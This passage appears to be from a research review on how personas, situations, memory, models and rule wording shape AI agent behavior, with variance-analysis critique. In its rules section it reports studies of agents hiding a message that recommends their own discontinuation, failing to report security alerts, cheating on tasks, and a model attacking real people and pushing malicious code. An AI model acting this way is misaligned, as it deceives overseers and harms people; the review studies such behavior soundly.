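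The percentage makes the drop look more decisive than it is, because the original score of 0.22 was already low. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores were above 0.33. The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.38. But the new version is much harder to understand, which could account for some of the drop. A second rewrite, of a persona described as wanting to examine every source, reduced consistency by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. In the main experiment the same persona had scored about zero with GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

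If the finding holds, an operator who wants the same conduct in every kind of task should write "Ask for a photograph of the damage" instead of "Be thorough". A persona made up of such instructions is close to a set of rules.

Direct instructions did not remove the story's effect either. The researchers replaced the persona with an order to devote at least 60% of actions to reading, talking or testing. The required action became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. The exception was the order to run tests in the theft story, which had no effect. The researchers suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its limit, yet tests made up only 19% of GPT-4o's actions there. The game may not have offered enough tests, since an agent can run each one only once per stage.

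### Places, life events and other people

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a described situation changes a model's answers to a personality questionnaire. They told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. The model then rated statements about itself, which gave it a score of up to 60 on each of five traits.

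Divorce had some of the largest effects. GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points, and its neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. Places usually had smaller effects. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points. But when the same model ran in AutoGen, an agent framework, its conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several places, so a situation's effect can depend on the framework.

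The researchers also report that models react to life events much more strongly than people do, but their figures don't support this for every model. In their table of average effects, divorce affects Claude less than any other event does, although in the text they describe shifts of 12 to 14 points.

An assigned personality limited the effect of events. Raising GPT-4o-mini's assigned extraversion from low to high increased its score from 21 to 53. Divorce then lowered the score by 3.3 points at the high setting and raised it by 0.7 at the low one. For a trait that the persona specified, the persona mattered far more than the event. The scores may have moved in opposite directions partly because a score near the top of the scale has more room to fall and one near the bottom has more room to rise.

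The statement that a model has lost its job also describes who the model is, and an operator could put it in SOUL.md. The other party's state is more clearly part of the situation, but the evidence for its effect is mixed. Harry and colleagues gave three models questions from users with six different psychological profiles, and the answers hardly differed between profiles. However, Fu and colleagues found that a user's political identity clearly affected a model's stance. Models may respond to some facts about a user and ignore others.

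### Memories from another agent

Memory is the part of an agent's situation most like a person's character, because it stays with the agent from one task to the next. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of memory with that of the persona. The researchers simulated a society of fifty agents that could post publicly, send private messages and talk in groups. All the agents used Qwen3.5-122B, and each had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory notes.

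In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved copies of the agents at intervals and combined the authoritarian agent's memory with the personas of twenty ordinary agents, and its persona with their memories. Each copy completed 40 tasks. The researchers used the results to calculate how far its behavior was from the ordinary agents' average, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

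| Distance from the ordinary average | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Exchanging either memory or persona moved an agent about 60% of the way toward the agent it borrowed from, and memory had a slightly larger effect. If we treat the four distances as ordinary scores, memory accounts for 55% of their variation, persona for 44% and the interaction between them for 1%.

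These shares don't cleanly separate memory from persona, because the authoritarian agent wrote its own notes and its memory therefore contains some of its persona's attitudes. All twenty exchanges also involved this same agent, whose behavior was far outside the ordinary range. A milder agent's memory might have had much less effect.

The researchers then tested live behavior by swapping two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarting the society. By that time the authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything. The ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no actions in the next 24 hours, while an unchanged copy of the ordinary agent took 49 actions. The authoritarian agent became active again with the ordinary agent's memory and history, but took only 4 actions. The conversation history could explain much of this, since a model that reads a long record of inactivity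 may continue it.

In a later swap between two active agents, one addressed 1,148 messages to particular agents, while its unchanged copy addressed 53. Swapping personas affected how many actions agents took about as much as swapping memory and history did. But it hardly affected whether they posted publicly or wrote privately, which depended mostly on the memory and history. These comparisons cover only six cases.

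In the society, the similarity of two agents' answers to personality questionnaires did not predict whether they would stay in touch. But pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met were 24% more likely than average to form a lasting connection. The pattern did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, so it may be specific to some models.

The memory results mean that a new persona may change an established agent's behavior less than it would change a new agent's. If a shop replaces its agent's brisk persona with a warm one but keeps the agent's months of notes about dishonest customers, the agent may remain suspicious.

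### Persona effects within one story

Someone who thinks the persona matters most could accept these results and point out that most agents work within one story. A refund agent, for example, never has to investigate a disease. Within the computer story, the persona accounted for as much as 64% of the variance in Wang and colleagues' data, averaged over the kinds of action. Every conversation in the first experiment of *Stable Personas* had the same task, so the situation could not explain any of the differences.

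This is a good argument for a single shop, though even there the requests vary. Mischel distinguished strong situations, where the right response is obvious and most people act alike, from weak ones, which leave room for individual differences. If a customer returns an unopened kettle after three days with a receipt, agents with almost any persona will probably approve the refund. If the customer returns it on day 34 with a cracked lid and a story of hardship, the persona can affect the decision more. A tester who uses only clear-cut requests may therefore conclude that the persona has little effect.

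A study with one story also can't separate a persona's general effect from its effect in that story, so both count toward the persona's share. We therefore can't infer from the 92% in *Stable Personas* how much the same persona would matter in a different task.

Persona and situation can each explain part of an agent's behavior. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) considers whether an agent that expresses one personality differently in different settings is adapting, as people do, rather than being inconsistent. On Fleeson's account, the request would largely determine a single refund decision, and the persona would show in the average over hundreds of them. That average is useful only while the mix of requests stays about the same. People tend to see the same places and people each week, which probably helps keep their weekly averages stable. An agent that moves from refunds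 to technical support gets a different mix of requests, so its earlier average may no longer describe it.

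## What the rules and their wording change

Suppose a shop's refund agent approves too many late claims, so the operator adds "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" to AGENTS.md, and approvals fall. The drop may have come from having any rule about late claims, from the 30-day limit, or from the direct wording. Many studies change all three at once and report the result as the effect of the rules.

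### Presence, content and phrasing

A separate comparison can isolate each one, provided the model, persona and requests stay the same.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | No rule about late claims | "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" |
| Content | "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" | "Refuse refunds requested more than 60 days after delivery" |
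| Phrasing | "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" | "Approve a refund only if the customer requests it within 30 days of delivery" |

Phrasing is the hardest to isolate, because both versions must require the same decision in every case. "Refunds are available for 30 days" can't replace a more specific rule, because it doesn't settle whether the customer's message or the agent's decision has to meet the deadline. A tester can check for such differences by asking people to apply each version to borderline requests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a similar filter for reworded test questions, discarding any rewrite that either of two judges found to differ in meaning or constraints.

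Even a small edit to a rule's wording can change its content. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, largely stopped complying with a regulation when its verb changed from "expects" to "recommends". This edit changed the regulation's content because a recommendation leaves the choice open. *The Troy Moment* (2026) attributes a shift in how agents handle impossible tasks to "prompt wording", although only one of its two prompts tells the agent to stop if the tests are flawed.

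These differences determine how a tester should treat each facet. The presence of a rule is a fixed facet because it has only two levels: the operator either includes the rule in the file or leaves it out. The content of a rule is fixed if the tester is comparing two particular policies, and random if the tester is sampling from the policies of many shops. Paraphrases are naturally random, because the operator's sentence is one of many that would express the same rule, and another shop would probably choose a different one. Messing likewise treats prompt variants as exchangeable only if they all measure the same thing.

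A paraphrase of the 30-day limit can't also be a paraphrase of the $100 limit, so a tester can't combine every wording with every rule. Wordings are *nested* within rules, written w:r. With several models (m), rules (r) and wordings (w), each score is:

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(r) + ν(w:r) + ν(mr) + ν(mw:r,e)

The variance of ν(w:r) measures how much behavior differs between wordings of the same rule. The last term combines the models' different reactions to those wordings with differences between runs. If a study has only one text per rule, ν(r) and ν(w:r) always change together, and the tester can't tell a strict rule from a well-written one. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same nested structure for reworded test questions and treats its estimate for rewording as an upper bound, because the estimate may include some variation between runs.

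### Adding and removing rules

There is fairly clear evidence that the presence of a rule affects an agent's behavior. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) examined changes to Skills, which are files of instructions for coding agents. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight models, most of them from the Qwen family. This narrow range means the effect depended little on which model was used.

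The rest of the file mattered more. Deleting a duplicate of a rule lowered compliance by 12 points. Deleting a rule that the maintainers had replaced lowered it by 58, presumably because the replacement required something different. A new rule also helped less when the agent had more to read. Updated files raised compliance by 37 to 42 points when the model gave a single short answer, but by 7 to 28 points when the input also contained tool descriptions and earlier work. A tester who tries a refund rule on one-line messages may therefore overestimate its effect in a long dispute.

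The effects of other instructions have varied widely between models. In *History Anchors* (2026), one sentence added to the system prompt raised the rate of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91 for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *CheatBench* (2026) added honesty reminders to tasks on which agents could cheat. The reminders often reduced cheating substantially without eliminating it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

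### Twelve factors in eleven environments

The largest study of instructions is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers measured what leads models to "unsanctioned behavior", meaning actions their operators would disapprove of. They built eleven environments from six scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a security analyst reviews alerts and can fail to report a serious one.

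The researchers tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They varied twelve factors independently, except for a few that didn't fit particular environments. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned actions |
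| Whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the agent faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

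In all, the researchers collected 628,653 runs, of which 21% contained unsanctioned behavior. That rate says little about ordinary use, because they had modified the environments until such behavior appeared. They were more interested in how the rate changed with each factor, which they estimated with a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, and b is a baseline for each combination of model and environment. Each c is the amount a factor's current setting adds to the log-odds. Raising *e* to the difference between the c values of two settings gives an odds ratio, which compares the odds of unsanctioned behavior under those settings.

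AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports odds ratios of roughly 1.5 for both a stated goal and a conflict of goals. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 2% to 3%, or 20% to 27%. The other two factors with the largest effects, instructions about misaligned actions and instructions about independence, were rules in the ordinary sense. Both usually changed behavior in the intended direction.

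In four environments, it was debatable whether the behavior was really misconduct. When the researchers left those out, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, while the effects of these rules hardly changed.

The researchers also estimated that strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation in behavior that the regression explained, not of all variation. For most models, the share was between 30% and 70%. For some combinations of model and environment, they estimated the most that any function of the varied settings could have predicted. A fuller regression captured about half of that maximum on average, and the twelve factors alone often captured much less. AISI adds that a different choice of factors might have changed the split.

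Even this study doesn't separate the effects of a rule's presence, content and phrasing. The factor for misaligned actions had five settings. One encouraged the agent to ignore common expectations, one was neutral, and three told it to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. Going from the neutral setting to a prohibition adds a rule, but going from encouragement to a prohibition reverses the rule's content. Two of the prohibitions forbid "misalignment", but one also lists examples such as deception and sabotage, so they differ in content as well as phrasing.

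A supplementary analysis comes closer to separating the effects of content and phrasing. It covers extra settings in some environments, which the researchers varied for diversity and left out of the main regression. Rewording the user's instructions had almost no effect on unsanctioned behavior, but changing the stated threshold for how serious a problem must be before the security analyst reports it had a large effect.

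One would expect this from a model that responds to the meaning of its instructions. An analyst told to report only grave problems may leave out an incorrect automated decision because it is following the rule. But the comparison is indirect, because the researchers rephrased a user's request, which is part of the situation, and changed the content of a rule. They didn't rephrase the rule about escalation, so the result can't show that the rule's wording is unimportant.

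Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models misbehaved less, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested.

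### Autonomy and memory on Moltbook

The four sets of rules in the Moltbook experiment combined two levels of autonomy with two levels of memory. The high-autonomy rules told agents to post freely and act on their own judgment. The low-autonomy rules told them to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe, and to hold back when uncertain. Agents with memory kept notes between sessions, while agents without it had their files wiped and were told to treat every session as new. Wilson and colleagues report these results:

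| Agent | Autonomy | Memory | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Yes | 89.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Drifter | High | No | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Yes | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | No | 93.2 | 5.3 | 11 |

Neither rule had a consistent effect. Without memory, the high-autonomy agent joined three fewer communities, but the low-autonomy agent joined seven more. By a simple calculation from the table, the interaction between autonomy and memory accounts for 83% of the variation in communities joined, 58% of the variation in length and about a third of the variation in questions. With only one agent per combination, these interactions could be partly or entirely due to chance.

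The researchers were surprised that Ghost joined eleven communities, the most of any agent in the experiment. They suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form attachments to particular communities, but Drifter had no memory either and joined only five. Ghost's behavior also went against its instructions to think carefully before joining new communities and to prefer short responses, and it wrote the longest posts and comments of the four agents.

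Vague rules may be part of the reason. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested whether agents that helped people reflect followed their system prompts. Rules that could be checked by counting, such as a maximum of two sentences per reply, changed what the agents did, though some of these rules failed. Rules about manner, such as not being too agreeable, had a partial effect or none. "Think carefully before joining" is closer to a rule about manner, whereas "Join no more than five communities" would be easy to check.

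The rule files required different things, so the experiment did not test wording. The files also differed in length, with ten lines on autonomy in one version and fourteen in the other, and the researchers wrote only one text for each version. In the memory condition, wiping an agent's files changed its situation as well as its text. Earlier conversations may also have stayed in the model's input after the wipe, because OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent.

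The new rules also conflicted with other instructions. The researchers added them to the end of the default AGENTS.md, which included instructions to ask before posting publicly and to write down anything worth remembering. Every agent, including those without memory, also had a shared file with an instruction to save the time of its last visit. The results therefore depend partly on how Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in this part of the experiment, handles conflicting instructions.

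### One regulation and twelve models

Okamoto and colleagues tested rules on many more models, twelve in all. They told a purchasing agent called Penny to keep costs down and choose a supplier of printer toner. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the three without it charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The system prompt described a regulation in one of three ways. It stated that purchases over $1,000 must use certified suppliers, reported that a regulation covered such purchases, or called compliance optional. The researchers combined each version with four levels of information about enforcement and ran each combination 25 times on each model.

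Overall, agents chose a certified supplier 43.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. The table shows some of the results from prompts that didn't mention a penalty.

| Certified supplier chosen | Stated as a requirement | Reported as a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 32% |
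| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% |

A simple calculation from the published rates for all twelve models attributes 38% of the variation across these two versions to the model, 37% to the version of the rule and 25% to their interaction. Random differences between runs would explain only about a tenth of that interaction. The rest comes from models such as Gemma, which always obeyed the requirement but usually bought the cheaper toner when the regulation was only reported. Testing with the requirement alone would have made ten of the twelve models look identical.

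These versions differ in what they require of the agent, although Okamoto and colleagues describe them as different framings of the same content. An agent that chooses the cheapest supplier under the optional version breaks no rule, but they count this as noncompliance. The 37% is therefore mostly an effect of what the rule requires rather than how an operator phrases it.

A general rule also affected some models much more than others. The researchers told the agents to follow all laws and regulations whatever the user asked, then measured compliance when users pressed for a cheaper supplier. The rule raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM. Some models had little room to improve, but GLM had plenty because it started at 8%.

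### Four ways to phrase one rule

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested phrasing most directly in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* They added one rule to the end of instruction files from real software projects. It required agents to put a short comment in every Python function they wrote or changed, and a program could check whether they did. The four versions of the rule were a direct command, a command with a reason, a sentence beginning with "If" and a prohibition on writing functions without the comment.

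The researchers ran each version three times on 86 tasks, using two Claude models in Claude Code and two open-weight models in Qwen Code, another coding scaffold. A session counted as compliant only if every new or changed function had the comment.

| Model | Command | Command with reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
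| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did worse than either command with every model, although the differences for Qwen3-Coder-Next were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that an agent overlooks the rule more easily when it first has to judge whether the condition applies. The best version varied by model. Giving a reason made almost no difference for Opus, reduced compliance for Sonnet and increased it for gpt-oss-120b.

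In an analysis that treats the sixteen rates as scores, the model and its scaffold account for 87% of the variation, the phrasing for 6% and their interaction for 7%. The phrasing's share is small partly because the two open-weight models rarely followed any version. Among the Claude models alone, the model accounts for 50%, the phrasing for 34% and the interaction for 16%. Phrasing would matter to an operator using Sonnet, since the command worked about four times as often as the prohibition on that model.

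Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one sentence for each of the four styles, so these shares describe those sentences rather than the styles in general. Another prohibition might have worked much better. The version with a reason also adds information about the comment's purpose, so it changes the content as well as the wording. The tasks came from only ten projects, and adding a harmless comment is unlike refusing an angry customer, where the rule conflicts with what someone wants.

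There is very little evidence on how the wording of rules affects an agent's behavior. Tsuchida and colleagues say that no one had studied the effect of a rule's writing style before them. Earlier work varied the length and structure of instruction files and the position of a rule within them, but did not find a change in compliance. No study appears to have tested several paraphrases of several rules on several models, which is the minimum needed to estimate how much wording matters in general.

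Studies of rewording other kinds of text have had mixed results. The form of the persona prompt made almost no difference in *Stable Personas*, and *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable change in four models' answers to 262 reworded questions. But *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reworded the instructions for a model that judged whether answers were harmful, and the measured rate of harmful answers changed by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A judge's instructions resemble rules more than a persona or a question does, so paraphrases of a refund rule may not be interchangeable.

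## Why studies report different shares

Estimates of the persona's share of the variation in agents' behavior range from below zero to 92%, and estimates of the model's share range from 0.3% to 87%. The table compares the main figures. Where researchers published averages but no shares, the shares were calculated from those averages using simple arithmetic.

| Study | Outcome | Levels compared | Statistic | Result |
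|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | ADHD questionnaire about oneself | 3 personas, 7 models, 3 prompt forms | Mixed model without interactions | Persona 92.3%, model 0.3%, prompt form 0.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Political stance of a comment | 3 personas, users with different identities and opinions | Eta squared, separately for 5 models | Persona 11–25%, user 10–21% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Words per post or comment | 4 personas, 4 models, 4 rule files, varied one layer at a time | Range | No shares; variance 11,180 for persona, 2,820 for model, 140 for rules |
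| Roytburg and Ippolito | Comments received per post | 43 personas, 4 models | In-sample R squared | Model 31.7%, persona 5.6% |
| Roytburg and Ippolito | The same | The same | Cross-validated R squared | Model 31.6%, persona −7.0% |
| *The Story Shapes the Agent* | Kinds of action taken | 10 personas, 3 stories | Eta squared, separately for 3 models | Story 5 to 31 times the persona, except for moves |
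| Alisch and colleagues | Distance from ordinary behavior | Ordinary or authoritarian persona and memory | Share of variation among averages | Memory 55%, persona 44%, interaction 1% |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Choice of a certified supplier | 12 models, 2 versions of a regulation | Share of variation among averages | Model 38%, rule 37%, interaction 25% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | Compliance with a coding rule | 4 models, 4 phrasings | Share of variation among averages | Model 87%, phrasing 6%, interaction 7% |
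| Järviniemi and colleagues | Unsanctioned actions | 12 features of the rules and situation | Regression on log-odds | Strategic features about half of the explained variation |
| *CoMPASS* | Encouragement of emotional attachment | 4 simulated users | Random-effects components | User 3.1% of the random variation |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. The studies differ in what they measured, which levels they chose and how they analyzed the results. Each of these choices can change a layer's share even if agents behave the same way.

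### What researchers measure

The persona's share is highest when a study measures the trait that the persona describes. It is lower for the stance of an agent's comments, and close to zero for the replies the agent gets from other agents, which no persona can specify. Since these studies also differ in other ways, the clearest evidence comes from experiments that measured the same agents twice.

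*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ADHD experiment with simulated students. On the questionnaire, models told only that they were students scored 18.2 out of 36, almost the same as models with the moderate ADHD persona (18.0). Observers who read the models' accounts of a school day gave the plain students 4.4 and the moderate ADHD persona 16.6. The moderate persona therefore seems to have no effect on the questionnaire scores but a 12-point effect on the observers' ratings. Part of that 12-point effect may come from the task instructions, which mentioned ADHD only for the ADHD personas.

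*Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI panels that make clinical decisions, cites three other papers that compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior, trait by trait, and also found that the two didn't match.

A persona can also describe the behavior being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on agents, including Solomon Asch's test of whether people go along with a group that gives a wrong answer. One persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". If an agent with this persona agrees with the group, it may only be following that description. The researchers acknowledge that the wording overlaps with several of the outcomes they measured and plan to test other phrasings.

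Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that copying from the persona description can't fully explain their questionnaire results, because the models gave consistent answers even to items that the description didn't mention, such as avoiding new challenges for lack of confidence. This suggests that a model can infer a whole profile from a short description, but the profile may still have little effect on what the model does.

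Results also depend on the scorer. In *CoMPASS*, a language model played a user who became increasingly attached to a chatbot, and two other models judged how far the chatbot encouraged this. One judge gave the lowest possible score to 52% of the chatbots' replies and the other to 9%. The highest average score for a chatbot was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and 2.4 times according to the second. Both judges ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

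*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the information an agent received affected its task score more than its model or its budget did. Ranking the layers by task success may therefore give a different result from ranking them by writing style.

### Which levels they choose

A layer's share grows with the square of the distance between its levels. In *Stable Personas*, the persona accounts for about 94% of the variance in self-reports, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Without the low persona, whose scores were close to zero, its share falls to about 71%, although the other two personas and their conversations are unchanged.

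Using widely spaced personas also makes other factors look less important. The form of the prompt accounted for only 0.5% of the variance overall. But with the moderate persona, self-reports averaged 15.1 when the prompt used numerical ratings, 19.3 when it used a paraphrase and 21.1 when it used ordinary prose. In these conversations, the form accounts for about 40% of the variance. That figure is more useful to an operator who has already settled on a moderate persona.

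The model's share is smaller when a study compares similar models. In *CoMPASS*, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.26 and an older Grok model averaged 0.99. Comparing Haiku with the Grok model would give about fifty times as much variance between models as comparing Haiku with Sonnet.

The two main studies of agents on social networks lean in opposite directions. Wilson and colleagues wrote their personas to contrast with one another, which favors a larger share for the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito used personas from real Moltbook agents, but tested only open-weight models of similar size.

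### Which statistic they report

In the earlier example with eight invented scores, the persona accounted for 44%, 0% or 23% of the variance, depending on the analysis. Published studies also differ in their analyses, and in several other ways.

In-sample R squared and eta squared both inflate the share of a factor that has many levels. This is why the persona's share in Roytburg and Ippolito's four-model runs fell from 5.6% to −7.0% under cross-validation. Personas could still have an effect despite the negative value, since a small effect is hard to estimate for 43 personas at once.

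The studies' figures also depend on which other factors the analysis includes. In the two-model runs, the model explains 10.2% of the variance when it is the only factor, but adds 6.0% when the analysis already includes the persona and the run. The individual run explains 35.0% by itself, and some of this overlaps with the model's share because different runs used different pairs of models.

Some researchers average repeated runs before they calculate shares. *The Story Shapes the Agent* averaged three, which removes much of the random variation and raises the shares of both story and persona. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that about half of the variance in its scores came from repeating the same configuration. With that much random variation, a layer that accounted for 20% of the variance among single runs would account for 33% after averaging five runs of each configuration. Shares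 calculated from published averages, such as those for Okamoto and Tsuchida, also leave out most of the random variation, so they tend to be high.

A percentage also depends on its denominator. The 3.1% that *CoMPASS* reports for simulated users is a share of the random variation only. Conversation type, model and their interaction, which the researchers treated as fixed, together explained 42.8% of the total variation, so the users account for only about 1.8% of the total. *CoMPASS* gives no separate share for the model.

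Even shares in the same row can measure different things. *Stable Personas* treated persona as a fixed effect and model as a random effect. Its 92.3% share for persona therefore describes only the three personas it tested, while its 0.3% share for model estimates how much models in general would differ.

### Which interactions they leave out

*Stable Personas* leaves any interaction between persona and model in the residual. With the moderate persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 15.7 and GPT OSS 120B averaged 22.1. GPT OSS's unusually high score didn't carry over to the high persona, so a single adjustment for each model can't capture the difference.

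The effect of the prompt's form also depends on the persona. Prompts with numerical ratings produced self-reports 6.0 points lower than prompts in ordinary prose for the moderate persona, but 1.9 points higher for the high one. These differences partly cancel in the average, which helps explain why the form's overall share is small. The researchers interpret the 6.8% residual as fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions, but it also contains these interactions.

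Other studies can't measure the interaction between model and persona. Wilson and colleagues changed one layer at a time, and *The Story Shapes the Agent* analyzed each model separately. Roytburg and Ippolito added the effects of model and persona together, but their text analysis suggests that the two interact. A classifier trained on one model's writing identified the persona 51% of the time for Gemma but only 22% for Qwen, so personas were much easier to recognize in some models' writing than in others'.

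Researchers who estimated interactions sometimes found that these were the largest source of variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models, each tested in four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a larger budget mainly helped agents that had enough information or a large enough model, and sometimes lowered other agents' scores.

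Interactions can be small. In Fu's study, they accounted for at most 5.4% of the variance in political comments, and in Alisch's study of exchanges, the interaction between memory and persona accounted for about 1%. An additive analysis might have been adequate in both studies, but the researchers could only know this because they had tested the combinations.

### How few levels they have

*CoMPASS* included 800 conversations but only four simulated users, so it can reveal little about a wider population. The users were a 22-year-old student, a 34-year-old fiction writer, a 41-year-old lawyer and a 58-year-old widower. The paper calls them personas, but they belong to the situation because they describe the user the agent talks to, not the agent itself.

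If the four simulated users were a random sample from a normally distributed population, a simple calculation would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 31% for the users' share of the random variation. The estimate may also be too low for real users, because Claude Sonnet 4 played all four and followed the same instructions on how to become more attached.

Testing few models causes the same difficulty. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show whether the study's ranking of the models would hold on other benchmarks and in other scaffolds.

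Small samples can support a conclusion when the difference is large enough. *The Story Shapes the Agent* used only three stories, but they explained at least five times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as its ten personas did. If stories and personas in general mattered equally, random samples of this size would produce a ratio of five or more in only about 2% of studies. But the samples weren't random, and half of the personas didn't imply any particular action, so the choice of personas is a more likely explanation for the result than chance.

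### Whether shares of variance measure causes

A larger and better-analyzed study would still face an objection from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. Shen and Feldman describe the article as part of his long dispute with biological determinism in *Diversity and its causes* (2022).

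Lewontin begins with single cases, such as two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much each contributed, because neither could have built the wall alone. He argues that genes and environment usually work together in this second way.

The same problem arises with the refund agents from the beginning. Model B with the brisk persona approved 10 improper requests, and model A with the warm persona approved 30. If an operator switches from the first agent to the second by changing the persona first, approvals go from 10 to 14 and then to 30, so the persona change adds 4 and the model change adds 16. If the operator changes the model first, approvals go from 10 to 4 and then to 30, so the model change removes 6 and the persona change adds 26. There is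 no correct way to divide the 20 extra approvals between model and persona.

Lewontin then argues that analysis of variance can always divide the variation in a population, but the result depends on which genes and environments are common there. To learn what would happen in a different environment, researchers instead need the *norm of reaction*, which describes how each genetic type develops in each environment.

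For agents, the norm of reaction is the table of results for every combination of model and persona. Suppose the shops in a marketplace run model A or model B, and the shops on each model are split evenly between two personas. If 90% of the shops run model A, persona accounts for 92% of the variance in approvals. If 90% run model B, persona accounts for 42%, and the interaction between model and persona becomes the largest source at 48%. The shares differ only because the mix of models differs, since each of the four combinations behaves the same way in both marketplaces. Even where persona accounts for 92% of the variance, switching personas on model B changes only 4 approvals in 100.

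Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that crediting one factor makes no sense in a single case, but thinks one factor can still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. However, he argues that analysis of variance measures this poorly. In a later article, he extends Lewontin's criticism of using the method to justify interventions.

The best reply is that an evaluator using generalizability theory wants to know how much a result would change with another acceptable persona or customer, which doesn't require measuring causes. The answer depends on which personas and customers are common, so shares should depend on that too, even though this makes them unsuitable for explaining causes. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot study that varies the factors that vary in deployment, to find which ones account for most of the variation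 before planning a larger study. In the marketplace dominated by model A, such a pilot would show that testing with one persona is risky.

This reply works only if researchers say which population they mean. The claim that the persona explains 92% of agents' behavior has no definite meaning until it specifies the behavior and the population, as in "the persona explains 92% of the variance in approvals among these shops." Kishore likewise treats deciding which prompts are acceptable as a substantive choice that researchers can't make using statistics.

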